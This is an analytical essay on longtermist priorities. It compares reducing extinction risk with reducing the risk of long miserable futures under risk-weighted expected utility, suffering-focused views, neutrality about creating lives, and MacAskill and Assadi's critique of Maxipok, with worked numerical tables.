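Direct work is a better response to the risk of misery than extinction is, because it dominates extinction. But neither direct work nor preventing extinction dominates the other. Preventing extinction gives a higher chance of a middling or happy future, while direct work gives a higher chance of avoiding the worst futures. The choice between them depends on attitude to risk and on the numbers.

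Neither Pettigrew nor Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make this comparison, but Pettigrew's figures are enough to calculate it. Suppose a donor can cut either risk by 1% of its present size for the same cost. Cutting the risk of extinction lowers it from 1% to 0.99%. This frees a probability of 10⁻⁴, which goes to the other three futures in proportion to their probabilities, so each becomes about 0.0101% more likely. Cutting the risk of the long miserable future lowers it from 10⁻⁷ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁸. This frees only 10⁻⁹, which goes to the middling future.

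Under expected value, cutting extinction risk raises the probability of the long happy future by 1.01 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying that by 10¹⁹ gives a gain of 10.1 billion units. Cutting the risk of misery removes 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁹, or 10 billion, units of expected suffering. At k = 1.5, cutting extinction risk raises the weight on the long happy future by only 4.8 × 10⁻¹², while cutting the risk of misery lowers the weight on the long miserable future by 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The next table gives the results in millions of units.

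| Change through | Extinction cut, expected value | Misery cut, expected value | Extinction cut, k = 1.5 | Misery cut, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | +10,101 | 0 | +48 | 0 |
| Middling future | +10 | about 0 | +15 | about 0 |
| Long miserable future | −101 | +10,000 | −152 | +15,000 |
| Total | +10,010 | +10,000 | −89 | +15,000 |

A risk-neutral donor should be almost indifferent between cutting the risk of misery and cutting the risk of extinction. For the risk-averse donor, cutting the risk of misery is worth 15 billion units and cutting the risk of extinction does slight harm. The totals for other degrees of risk aversion show that the two differ in value even for donors much less risk-averse than those for whom preventing extinction is harmful.

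| k | 1% cut in extinction risk (millions) | 1% cut in the risk of long misery (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10,010 | +10,000 |
| 1.1 | +3,410 | +11,000 |
| 1.2 | +1,100 | +12,000 |
| 1.3 | +297 | +13,000 |
| 1.4 | +14 | +14,000 |
| 1.5 | −89 | +15,000 |
| 2.5 | −228 | +25,000 |

At k = 1.2, a mild aversion to risk, the cut in the risk of misery is already worth eleven times as much. The value of preventing extinction reaches zero at about k = 1.41, as in Pettigrew's own comparison.

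The near tie at k = 1 is a coincidence of the numbers he chose, and a short formula shows what produces it. Let e be the probability of extinction, p that of the long happy future and q that of the long miserable one. A 1% cut in extinction risk makes every other future more likely by a fraction 0.01 × e/(1 − e). For small changes, this raises the weight on the long happy future by k × p^k times that fraction, and the weight on the long miserable future by k × q times the same fraction. A 1% cut in the risk of misery lowers the weight on the long miserable future by 0.01 × k × q. The two extreme futures are equally far from zero, and the middling one matters much less, so the misery cut comes out ahead when

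q > e × p^k

For the misery cut to be the better choice, the probability of the long miserable future must exceed the probability of extinction multiplied by the risk-weighted probability of the long happy future. With Pettigrew's figures and k = 1, both sides are 10⁻⁷. Any aversion to risk shrinks the right side and so makes the misery cut better.

The comparison depends heavily on the probability of extinction. If that probability is one in six, as Toby Ord estimates, and the probabilities of the two extreme futures stay the same, a risk-neutral donor gets about twenty times as much value from the extinction cut as from the misery cut. The misery cut becomes the better choice only when k reaches about 1.25.

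The comparison otherwise holds over a wider range of probabilities than Pettigrew's conclusion. With probabilities of 10% for the happy future and 0.1% for the miserable one, which reverse his verdict at k = 1.5, reducing the chance of the miserable future is still worth about three times as much as reducing the chance of extinction. With his other figures, it is also worth more until the probability of the long miserable future falls to about four in ten billion, a hundredth of the probability at which his conclusion reverses. A person can therefore reject the claim that survival is a bad bet and still have reason to put the next dollar into preventing the worst futures.

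All of this assumes that equal proportional cuts cost the same, and nobody has shown that they do. The extinction cut removes 100,000 times as much probability as the misery cut, so the assumption makes the same absolute reduction in probability 100,000 times as expensive for the long miserable future as for extinction. If the same absolute reduction cost the same for both, even a risk-neutral donor should work on the worst futures. If a 1% cut in the risk of misery cost twenty times as much as a 1% cut in extinction risk, a donor with k = 1.2 should prevent extinction, but for a donor with k above 1.41, preventing extinction would not be worthwhile at any price. It is also hard to know whether a donation has achieved anything when it aims to change a probability by one in a billion.

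The example also treats the donor's effect on each risk as separate, although some projects, especially in AI safety, might lower both. And it assumes that direct work never backfires. Because the long miserable future is weighted so heavily, a project that raised its probability by 1% would do as much harm as a successful one does good.

### Looking only at the worst outcome

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best, is the limit of risk aversion. In REU it corresponds to a risk function that is 1 when p = 1 and 0 everywhere else, which p^k approaches as k grows. The results at this limit are stranger than a simple strengthening of the priority of the worst futures.

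Nick Bostrom objects that maximin implies we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow. He argues that no action can rule out extinction completely, so if extinction is the worst that can happen, maximin amounts to choosing whatever would be best on the assumption that it is coming soon. He prefers to maximise the probability that things turn out acceptably.

The remark depends on extinction being the worst outcome. If a billion years of misery is possible, a person who follows maximin must ask what would be best given that misery. Shortening it by one year would spare 10 billion people a year of suffering, which in Pettigrew's units is worth as much as a year of extraordinary happiness for the same number of people. Any project that could shorten the misery by more than a year, or make it a little less intense throughout, would therefore be better than a year-long party for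 the whole world. If no such project exists, the party is again the best choice, because it adds a little happiness to every possible future, including the worst.

Under this rule, making the worst future less likely has no value. In Pettigrew's model, a long miserable future remains possible whether we do nothing, prevent extinction or cut the risk of misery by 99%, so all three options have the same worst outcome and the same rank. Easwaran points out that this version of the rule, which he calls classic maximin, violates stochastic dominance. The rule would treat Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's two ways of using the freed probability as equally good, unless the work removed the risk of misery entirely.

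The value of cutting the risk therefore rises with k only up to a point. In Pettigrew's model it peaks when k is about 10 million, where the weight on the long miserable future is already 63%, and then falls back towards zero. Moderate risk aversion is far below this peak.

Easwaran proposes a better limiting case, in which the risk function runs from 0 to infinity instead of from 0 to 1, such as r(p) = −log(1 − p). The worst outcome then has infinite weight, so the option with the better worst outcome always ranks higher. If two options share the same worst outcome, their other outcomes determine the ranking, and the rule respects stochastic dominance. With Pettigrew's numbers, a 1% cut in the risk of long misery gains about 10¹⁷ units under this function, while a 1% cut in extinction risk loses about 10¹⁵ because it makes the long miserable future slightly more likely.

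This fixes the indifference but makes an extreme demand. Under the logarithmic function, the value of reducing the risk of misery depends almost entirely on the proportion removed, so halving a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a long miserable future is worth about as much as halving a 10% chance. A person who followed the rule would spend as much to prevent the most far-fetched dystopia as to prevent a likely one, if the same money would halve either risk.

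Buchak rules out such attitudes on other grounds. She thinks maximin is unreasonable because it gives no weight to venturesomeness. She tentatively suggests that a reasonable person can care about the worse half of the possible outcomes at most about five times as much as the better half, which corresponds to a k of roughly 2.5. Within that limit, a high enough chance of a wonderful future can outweigh the worst futures, so the worst futures do not always come first.

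## The case for still putting extinction first

Pettigrew's argument depends heavily on the assumption that a middling future is worth almost nothing. A risk-averse person who expects most survivors to have decent lives, and who thinks futures worse than extinction are unlikely, can still put preventing extinction first. Greaves and MacAskill's point that risk aversion favours preventing catastrophes seems to support that priority.

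They use this argument, however, to defend longtermism against spending on near-term benefits, not to rank extinction against worse futures. A permanent tyranny is also a catastrophe, so the same reasoning favours preventing it. The ranking depends on which outcomes are possible and how much better ordinary outcomes are than extinction.

### When nothing is worse than extinction

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of early extinction (worth 0), a 60% chance of a modest future (worth 50), and a 30% chance of a flourishing one (worth 100). One project cuts the chance of extinction to 9% and splits the freed percentage point between the other two futures in proportion to their original probabilities. Another leaves the chance of extinction unchanged and moves one percentage point from the modest future to the flourishing one.

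| Project | Gain in expected value | Gain in REU, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Cut extinction from 10% to 9% | +0.67 | +1.01 |
| Move one point from modest to flourishing | +0.50 | +0.31 |

With the risk function r(p) = p², risk aversion raises the value of preventing extinction by half and lowers the value of the other project by about two fifths. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) multiplies the step from extinction to the modest future by r(0.9) and the step from modest to flourishing by r(0.3). As p increases, p² rises 1.8 times as fast as p near 0.9, but only 0.6 times as fast near 0.3.

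We can now add a miserable future worth −100, as far below extinction as the flourishing future is above it, with a 1% chance taken from the modest future. Preventing extinction then makes misery slightly more likely, and the donor can also work on preventing misery directly. The next table compares cutting each risk by a tenth. Cutting extinction risk again spreads the freed probability over all the surviving futures, while cutting misery risk moves it to the modest one.

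| Project | Gain in expected value | Gain in REU, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Cut extinction from 10% to 9% | +0.65 | +0.96 |
| Cut misery from 1% to 0.9% | +0.15 | +0.29 |

Reducing extinction risk is favored over reducing the risk of a miserable future by about 4.3 to 1 without risk aversion, and still by about 3.4 to 1 with it. With r(p) = p^k, reducing the risk of misery becomes the better choice only when k reaches about 15, far beyond the 2.5 or so that Buchak treats as the limit of reasonable risk aversion. At k = 2, it would be better only if the miserable future were about four times as bad as the flourishing one is good.

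This result depends on the value assigned to the modest future. If that value is 5 instead of 50, reducing the risk of misery becomes better than reducing the risk of extinction at a k of about 2.25, just inside Buchak's limit. Surviving into a modest future then adds little value, so the case for preventing extinction rests on the chance of flourishing, which risk aversion discounts. Pettigrew's middling future is worth far less still, at a hundred-millionth of the value of his best one. The dispute is therefore partly about how good an unremarkable future would be, and a longtermist who thinks ordinary lives are clearly worth living has good reason to reject Pettigrew's figure.

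Risk aversion does not always raise the value of preventing extinction, even when no possible future is worse than extinction. If we remove the long miserable future from Pettigrew's model and give its probability to the middling one, lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁵ is worth about 1,011 million units in expected value but only 6.3 million with risk aversion set at k = 1.5. Most of the expected value comes from the one-in-100,000 chance of a wonderful future, which the risk function discounts heavily. In this case Greaves and MacAskill's remark is wrong about the size of the benefit, although the benefit is still far larger than the roughly 7,000 years of life that the same money could save among sick children.

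Greaves and MacAskill's own estimates also depend on unlikely outcomes. They calculate that even a 0.01% chance of humanity filling the Milky Way contributes at least 10³² to the expected number of future beings. At k = 1.5, that chance gets a weight of one in a million, which reduces the contribution to 10³⁰. At k = 2, the contribution falls to 10²⁸. Both figures are far above the 10²⁴ they use in their main calculations, so this degree of risk aversion leaves plenty of reason to care about the far future. But a galaxy could also hold a vast amount of suffering, and these numbers do not show whether a risk-averse person should work on preventing extinction or preventing the worst futures.

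### What Rethink Priorities modelled

Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* introduces the CURVE sequence, a 2023 series of studies that tests how far priorities depend on maximizing expected value. Laura Duffy's study of risk aversion compares work on existential risk with work on animal welfare and global health. To represent aversion to the worst states of the world, Rethink Priorities applies REU to eight possible states. These are the possible combinations of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether egg-laying hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

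The study includes a safer and a riskier kind of existential-risk project. The riskier kind has a larger expected effect, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Each kind has one version whose effects last 100 to 1,000 years and another whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The table gives scores for some of the options in powers of ten, so a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit for every $1,000 spent. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing.

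| Project | Expected value | REU, moderate risk aversion | REU with strong ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential-risk project, longer effects | 5 | 4 | −4 |
| Safer existential-risk project, longer effects | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Safer existential-risk project, shorter effects | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation (bed nets) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

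Under REU, the existential-risk projects with longer effects still score at least as well as anything else in the table. But every existential-risk project's score falls by an order of magnitude, while the scores for hen campaigns and bed nets stay the same. Adding strong ambiguity aversion makes the riskier project count as harmful, because the calculation then gives extra weight to the possibility that it raises existential risk.

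None of the model's eight states contains a long future of suffering, though Duffy lists future suffering risks as a possible extension. The study compares extinction work only with work on hens, shrimp and malaria, so it cannot show whether a risk-averse donor should prefer extinction work to preventing the worst futures.

However, the result for ambiguity aversion helps the case for putting extinction first. Some work on preventing extinction is well understood. Greaves and MacAskill describe NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which by 2012 had spent $71 million and tracked more than 90% of the asteroids at least a kilometre wide in near-Earth orbit. Finding asteroids seems unlikely to do much harm. Nobody has comparable evidence for projects that aim to prevent permanent tyranny or astronomical suffering, and a backfire there would be especially bad under REU. A donor who dislikes uncertain probabilities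 as well as bad outcomes could reasonably prefer the better-understood work.

But the best-understood risks are also among the smallest. The chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide will hit Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 150 million. Engineered pandemics are probably far more dangerous, but estimates of their risk are much less certain. Greaves and MacAskill cite a study whose three methods gave estimates from one in 600,000 to one in 50 for the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century.

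### Survivors can change course

Extinction cannot be undone, but people who survive can learn more and correct their mistakes. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, compare humanity to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls back and forth until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one of the holes. If we are unsure whether the future will be good, preventing extinction leaves later generations, who will know more, free to decide. Economists and philosophers call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

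Some of the best things a longtermist can do now depend on human survival. Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research into which projects help the far future most, or saving money in a fund that pays out when a good opportunity appears. Both are attractive to a donor who can't yet tell whether to prioritize preventing extinction or preventing worse futures, but both are worthless if nobody is left to use the research or the money.

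Option value can be large even for someone who chooses by REU. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example, each planet faces a 30% chance of a dystopia worth −100 and a 70% chance of a utopia worth 100. With r(p) = p², that gamble is worth −2, slightly less than an empty planet at 0. If people could always recognise a dystopia and end it, the same gamble would be worth 49. A one-in-ten chance of ending it raises the value to about 2.3, and a chance of just under 5% is enough to break even. A risk-averse person who sees any reasonable prospect of escape should therefore want humanity to survive.

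However, the worst futures are the ones people would be least likely to escape. If a tyranny lasts a billion years, its subjects could not end it. The golf ball image applies here too, since the same writers count lasting rule by advanced AI among the states that would persist. Option value is therefore a reason to prevent any irreversible loss of control, of which extinction is only the clearest case.

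In Pettigrew's calculation, option value is a reason to assign a low probability to the long miserable future and a higher one to the long happy future, but it does not add a separate term. His one-in-ten-million chance of a long miserable future is the chance of misery that nobody ends, so it should already allow for people's attempts to escape. Whether that chance should be low enough to reverse his conclusion depends on estimates of how likely the worst futures are.

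### Does waiting lose its value under REU?

The full two-planet example directly undercuts the argument from option value. Under REU, humanity would rather end its civilisation immediately than wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it empty the other planet too. The table compares these two plans with two others, again using r(p) = p².

| Plan | REU |
|---|---|
| Neither planet has a civilisation | 0 |
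| End ours now and leave the other alone | −2 |
| Leave both civilisations alone | −4 |
| Wait, then end both if the technology works and only ours if it fails | −15.5 |

An even chance of the best outcome in the table, and otherwise the second best, ranks below everything else. Critics of REU already knew that it can make it better to turn down free information. Buchak replies that information can mislead, so it carries its own risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that this reply does not work for a new ability, because an ability does not mislead anyone. They leave open whether the result is a strong reason to abandon REU.

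The example counts against REU, or at least against one way of applying it, more than against option value. Humanity could wait, ignore the technology and end only its own civilisation, which is worth the same −2 as acting now. Waiting scores −15.5 only because humanity can predict that it will use the technology if it works. At that point an empty planet is worth 0 and the gamble −2, so REU recommends emptying the planet, although today it recommends against any plan that includes doing so. The loss comes from this conflict between its present and later recommendations.

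Sheila, the birdwatcher, could solve the same kind of problem by working out on Monday that she would gamble again on Tuesday. Here, such foresight makes waiting look bad, so Pettigrew's defence of REU in her case does not carry over.

A supporter of REU could apply the rule in stages. If the technology works, humanity ends up with 0, and if it fails, with a gamble worth −2. Applying REU to an even chance of those two values gives −2 + r(½) × 2, or −1.5, so waiting now beats acting at once. But this method gives different values to prospects with identical final chances. A single lottery with a 15% chance of dystopia, a 50% chance of an empty planet and a 35% chance of utopia is worth −15.5, while a coin toss between an empty planet and the original gamble is worth −1.5. A person who cares only about outcomes and their probabilities will find that hard to accept.

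Other kinds of risk aversion avoid the problem. Suppose someone counts a dystopia three times as heavily as a utopia of the same size and otherwise maximizes expected value, as on the older account. Ending only our civilisation is then worth 0.3 × −300 + 0.7 × 100, or −20, and waiting is worth half of that, −10. This person has as much reason to dread the gamble as the REU maximizer does, but still wants the chance to remove it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh similarly distinguish wanting to avoid great suffering, which gives reasons to delay extinction, from wanting to avoid great risks, which can remove those reasons.

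So a longtermist who accepts REU cannot appeal to option value without saying how the rule applies to a series of choices. This question matters elsewhere too. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson argues that a planner who weighs a risky policy together with later risks should accept some policies that look too risky on their own.

### The people now alive

Extinction this century would probably kill everyone alive at the time, and nearly every moral view condemns that, including views that give no weight to creating happy people. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Greaves and MacAskill describe extinction as in itself at worst neutral on such a view, because people who are never born are not made worse off. But a pandemic that killed eight billion people would still be terrible for its victims on the same view. This argument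 does not apply to an extinction that nobody suffers, such as one caused by a slow fall in births.

How much the harm to living people adds to the case depends on what else a person values. In Pettigrew's model it adds little, because it is weighed against a possible 10¹⁹ years of misery. If the eight billion people now alive have about forty years left each, extinction would take some 3.2 × 10¹¹ years of life from them. Even if each of those years were as good as life can be, counting them in full would offset only about half of the 8.9 million units that a risk-averse donor loses by preventing extinction at k = 1.5. The harm matters more to someone who thinks that we have special duties to living people, or who is unsure that total welfare is the right measure.

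A donor who values only the people of the next few generations could still fund work on existential risk. Rethink Priorities tests this in a companion study, also by Duffy, that counts only benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years. It simulates twelve projects that cost $100 million each, with assumed chances of success. The table compares three of them with the Against Malaria Foundation.

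| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Healthy years gained per $1,000 | Value per $1,000 under REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious assumptions | 20% | 55% | 13 | about 2.5 |
| Middle assumptions | 90% | 90% | 188 | about 25 |
| Optimistic assumptions | 90% | 90% | 844 | about 125 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | – | – | 19 | about 20 |

The middle project lowers existential risk by an expected 0.016 percentage points per billion dollars, and the optimistic one by 0.072. Without risk aversion, the middle project does ten times as much good as bed nets, but under REU it is barely ahead. Duffy writes that aversion to bad states of the world raises the value of existential-risk work relative to other causes. The figures show the opposite, since risk aversion shrinks the optimistic project's lead over bed nets from about 44 times to about 6.

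Most of the years in these totals belong to people not yet born. Counting only people now alive, and assuming each has forty years left, would cut the risk-neutral figures for the three projects to about a quarter. The middle project would then gain about 47 healthy years per $1,000, more than twice as many as bed nets, and the cautious project would gain about 3.

When an extinction risk is small, the lives of people now alive are not enough to justify prioritizing it. Greaves and colleagues, in their essay on long-term thinking, cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the system would cost $400 per life saved. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it would save about 4,000 lives in expectation, at $5 million each, while malaria nets save a life for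 around $4,000.

Harm to people alive today is a reason to put extinction first only if the worst futures would arrive late. A tyranny that took hold within the next few decades would harm many of the same people extinction would kill, and if it kept them in torment, most of them might prefer extinction.

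## Reaching the same priority without aversion to risk

On Pettigrew's figures, a risk-neutral donor is almost indifferent between equal proportional cuts in the risk of extinction and the risk of long misery, so a small change in how the donor values outcomes is enough to put misery first. For example, if suffering counts twice as much as happiness, a 1% cut in the risk of misery is worth about twice as much as a 1% cut in the risk of extinction, even without risk aversion. Some longtermists do give suffering extra weight. Others think the absence of future people is no loss, and others argue from ordinary expected value that survival is not the only thing worth working on.

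### Giving suffering more weight

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most of them allow that other things matter too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) supports these views with thought experiments.

In one thought experiment, a traveller can reach only one of two planets. On the first, 1,000 beings live in misery, and the traveller could give them the means to live happily. The second is empty, and the traveller could create a million happy beings there. Many people would help the 1,000. Yet hardly anyone would create a million miserable beings to keep 1,000 existing ones happy. Creating new misery seems to matter much more than creating new happiness.

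In another case, 1,000 Buddhist monks are meditating in perfect contentment. Their temple will collapse in ten minutes and nobody can save them, but pressing a button would fill it with a harmless gas that turns contentment into euphoria. Pressing the button seems kind but hardly urgent, whereas turning the mild pain of 1,000 people into agony would obviously be terrible.

The hardest case is a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Some people would take the torture. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that accepting a trade for oneself does not justify imposing it on others. Someone who walks across hot sand to swim in the sea gets to enjoy the swim, but if a computer creates some minds that feel only the hot sand and others that feel only the swim, the first group gets nothing in return. This is a good reason not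 to make some people suffer for the happiness of others, but it is as much about fairness as about how bad suffering is. Someone could accept it and still think a year of misery is exactly as bad as a year of bliss is good.

Suffering-focused views differ in how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Some require a great deal, and others hold that no amount is enough. The stricter views face an objection about scale. Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, a review of Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, imagines a civilisation spread across the universe in which everyone has an amazing life apart from a few minutes of very mild discomfort. The discomforts add up to an astronomical total, so this future counts as a serious s-risk on Baumann's definition. If happiness could never compensate for suffering, it would also be worse than a small hell. The Center for Reducing Suffering's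 *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes a reply to this kind of objection. It also discusses views that give absolute priority only to extreme suffering, which avoid the problem. Any view that gives suffering moderate extra weight avoids it too, since an amazing life outweighs a few minutes of mild discomfort even if the discomfort counts a hundred times as much.

### Where suffering focus and risk aversion part

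A suffering-focused view changes the value of an outcome, while risk aversion changes the weight it gets in a gamble. To separate the two, suppose ten billion people will live, and each billion adds 1 to total welfare if happy and subtracts 1 if miserable. In the mixed future, nine billion people are certain to be happy and one billion to be miserable. In the shared gamble, there is a 90% chance that everyone is happy and a 10% chance that everyone is miserable.

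| Prospect | Expected total welfare | Expected value if suffering counts ten times | REU, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed future | 8 | −1 | 8 |
| Shared gamble | 8 | −1 | 6.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The suffering-focused person thinks both futures are slightly worse than extinction and has no preference between them. The risk-averse person thinks both are much better than extinction and prefers the mixed future because it is certain. The older account of risk aversion, which treats value as a concave function of total welfare, gives the same ranking as REU. Neither form of risk aversion can make a guaranteed future with positive total welfare worse than extinction, however many people suffer in it.

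The two attitudes also lead to different choices when nobody suffers. Someone who gives suffering extra weight but values happiness linearly would take Sheila's gamble on 100 birds over a guaranteed 49.

In Pettigrew's model, a risk-neutral donor would have to count suffering about 100 times as heavily as happiness for preventing extinction to be a change for the worse. Setting the risk-aversion parameter k to about 1.41 gives the same result. His argument that survival is a bad bet therefore depends heavily on risk aversion, while the argument that direct work on the worst futures can compete with preventing extinction depends on it very little.

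Unlike risk aversion, the hundredfold weight would also make the long happy future worse than extinction if 1% of its people lived in misery. The resulting priority would also be less sensitive to changes in the probabilities. Making both extreme futures a hundred times likelier reverses Pettigrew's verdict at k = 1.5, but it makes little difference to the suffering-focused donor, whose choice depends on the ratio between the two probabilities.

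### From suffering to the worst futures

Giving priority to reducing suffering does not by itself favour work on the worst futures, because a donor could instead try to reduce the ordinary suffering that most futures will contain. Baumann (2020) argues that a focus on s-risks needs three premises: that the long-term future matters most, that preventing severe suffering has priority over other goals, and that preventing particularly bad outcomes is the most effective way to reduce expected suffering.

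He supports the last of these by comparing a future with no severe suffering, a future with about as much as today, and a future with an astronomical amount. The last two differ in suffering far more than the first two do. If the worst future held a million times as much suffering as the present, lowering its probability by one in a million would prevent as much expected suffering as replacing a future certain to resemble the present with one free of severe suffering. This calculation uses ordinary expected value and doesn't assume risk aversion.

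Baumann accepts only a moderate version of the conclusion. Much future suffering may occur in average futures, or in ones that are bad but not extreme, and he thinks taking expected values seriously can easily turn into letting remote possibilities dictate every choice. In *Avoiding the Worst* he puts the probability of an s-risk at one in a thousand or more, which is not remote. Rozas objects that expected value reasoning would still prioritize a far less likely s-risk if it were bad enough.

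Moving to REU would not help with that objection. The weight on a very unlikely worst outcome is about k times its probability, so making the outcome ten times less likely and ten times worse leaves its importance the same. Rozas suggests concentrating on more likely s-risks, even if they are less severe.

Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally can also reach this priority if they expect the future to go badly. Baumann sees the rapid growth of factory farming as a possible model for how artificial minds could be treated. But he also notes that technology may make it easier to get what we want without causing suffering, and that few people want to cause harm for its own sake.

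### When the absence of future people is no loss

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) discusses a related view, the Asymmetry, on which we ought to avoid creating bad lives but nothing requires us to create good ones. Anyone who holds either view will reject most of what longtermists think makes extinction bad, since they won't count the trillions of happy people who never live as a loss.

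This does not defeat the case for longtermism. As the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper points out, preventing extinction is only one way to affect the far future. If people will exist anyway, it still matters how well they live.

Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, compares a world of two people, with welfare 2 and 3, with two larger worlds, one that adds a third person at 4 and one that adds a third person at 5. Neutrality implies that neither addition makes the world better or worse. If all three worlds were therefore equally good, adding a person at 4 would be as good as adding a person at 5, which is false. A neutral person must instead say that the small world is incommensurable with each of the larger ones, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

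This has the odd consequence that adding people can offset a real harm, which the philosopher John Broome describes by calling neutrality greedy. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 3 and 4, and a third person is added at 1. The new world is no worse. Changing it so that all three people are at 3 makes it better, because welfare is more equal and the total is higher. The result therefore cannot be worse than the original world, even though one of the two original people has lost a unit of welfare.

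Gains can disappear in the same way. Steele compares extinction with a world at peace, in which living people gain enormously and their many descendants have excellent lives. Because that world contains extra people, under neutrality it is incommensurable with extinction, not better. Steele suggests this is arguably the most disturbing thing about neutrality.

Neutrality covers only lives that are worth living, so adding billions of miserable lives still makes the world worse. In Pettigrew's model, someone who is neutral in this way can say that the long miserable future is worse than extinction, while the middling and happy futures are neither better nor worse than it. This gives them a reason to prioritize preventing misery over preventing extinction without being averse to risk, at least as far as future people are concerned.

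Neutral views disagree about futures that contain both happiness and misery. If happy lives add no value and miserable lives subtract it, the mixed future of nine billion happy and one billion miserable people is worse than extinction. If a neutral person uses total welfare to compare worlds of the same size, as Steele does for much of her discussion, the mixed future is incommensurable with extinction, because the happiness of the added people offsets the misery.

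MichaelA's comments on Greaves and MacAskill's paper, *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”* (2021), combine neutrality with risk aversion. A neutral person has no strong reason to prevent extinction for the sake of future people. A risk-averse person, in the older sense, places little value on improving a future that is already good. Someone who is both might have only one longtermist priority left, preventing futures worse than extinction. If nobody could find promising work of that kind, longtermism itself would be in doubt. MichaelA tentatively thinks such work exists, but notes that the margin may be small, since Greaves and MacAskill's example of influencing a future world government is only about 30 times as valuable as giving to a malaria charity.

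Moderate risk aversion lowers the value of improving good futures but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, moving a percentage point of probability from a modest future to a flourishing one lost about two fifths of its value under REU with r(p) = p², but was still worthwhile. Only risk aversion so strong that extra welfare beyond some level hardly counts would rule out such work.

The Asymmetry may not be compatible with REU, which requires ranking outcomes from worst to best. If extinction and a happy future are incommensurable, no such ranking exists. Thomas reviews many other difficulties in combining the Asymmetry with a plausible treatment of uncertainty. Giving happy lives a value of exactly zero restores the ranking, but then no outcome is better than extinction, and preventing extinction can only do harm, whether or not the person choosing is risk-averse. Not all supporters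 of the Asymmetry accept such conclusions. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on a working paper of his that denies that the Asymmetry supports anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children.

### Better futures on ordinary expected value

Bostrom turned his preference for acceptable outcomes into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule treats a painless extinction and a permanent hell as equal failures, so it gives no priority to preventing the worst futures. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, reject Maxipok for a different reason, that it ignores improvements to futures that are not catastrophes.

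In their main example, advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but would lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Maxipok favours forming the government, even though doing so has an expected value of 95% of a free future's, compared with 99% without it.

They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with the subscript b for the baseline and x for the action:

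Overall impact = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. For the world government they are +1% and −5%.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if the second term were always small. This would be true if every likely future were either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we did could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and examine several reasons for believing it.

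One argument is that any decent civilisation might gradually find its way to the best kind of society. They answer that a single immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. A more careful version is that selfish wants are easy to satisfy, so very rich people might spend almost all the rest of their wealth on moral goals. But some selfish wants, such as living as long as possible, have no natural limit, and people with moral goals may be wrong about morality and, for example, fill space with temples to their god.

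Another possibility is that value has an upper limit, which a merely good future would nearly reach. A hundred billion people living wonderful, free lives in the solar system seems close to ideal, and few of us would risk it for a tiny chance of something better. MacAskill and Assadi accept the appeal of this but doubt that badness has a matching limit, because a hell ten times as large seems roughly ten times as bad. If a good solar system is near the upper limit, a hell that used all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Any chance of such a hell above one in 10²² would then make survival bad in expectation.

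Putting an upper limit on the value of total welfare is a strong form of the older account of risk aversion. With no lower limit, it leads to Pettigrew's conclusion even when the probability of misery is absurdly small, whereas REU at k = 1.5 requires a probability of at least four in a hundred million. MacAskill and Assadi conclude from this that such a limit cannot support Maxipok.

Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than ordinary good uses, so that any future without it was almost worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about whether the best use is that much better, but they argue that Dichotomy would not follow even if it were. Different groups may control different parts of space, and only some may use their share well. The value of the whole would then depend on how much each group controlled, and could fall anywhere between the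 extremes. They add that someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should usually expect a spread of outcomes, because averaging a two-humped distribution with a smooth one fills in the middle.

### Whether early influence lasts

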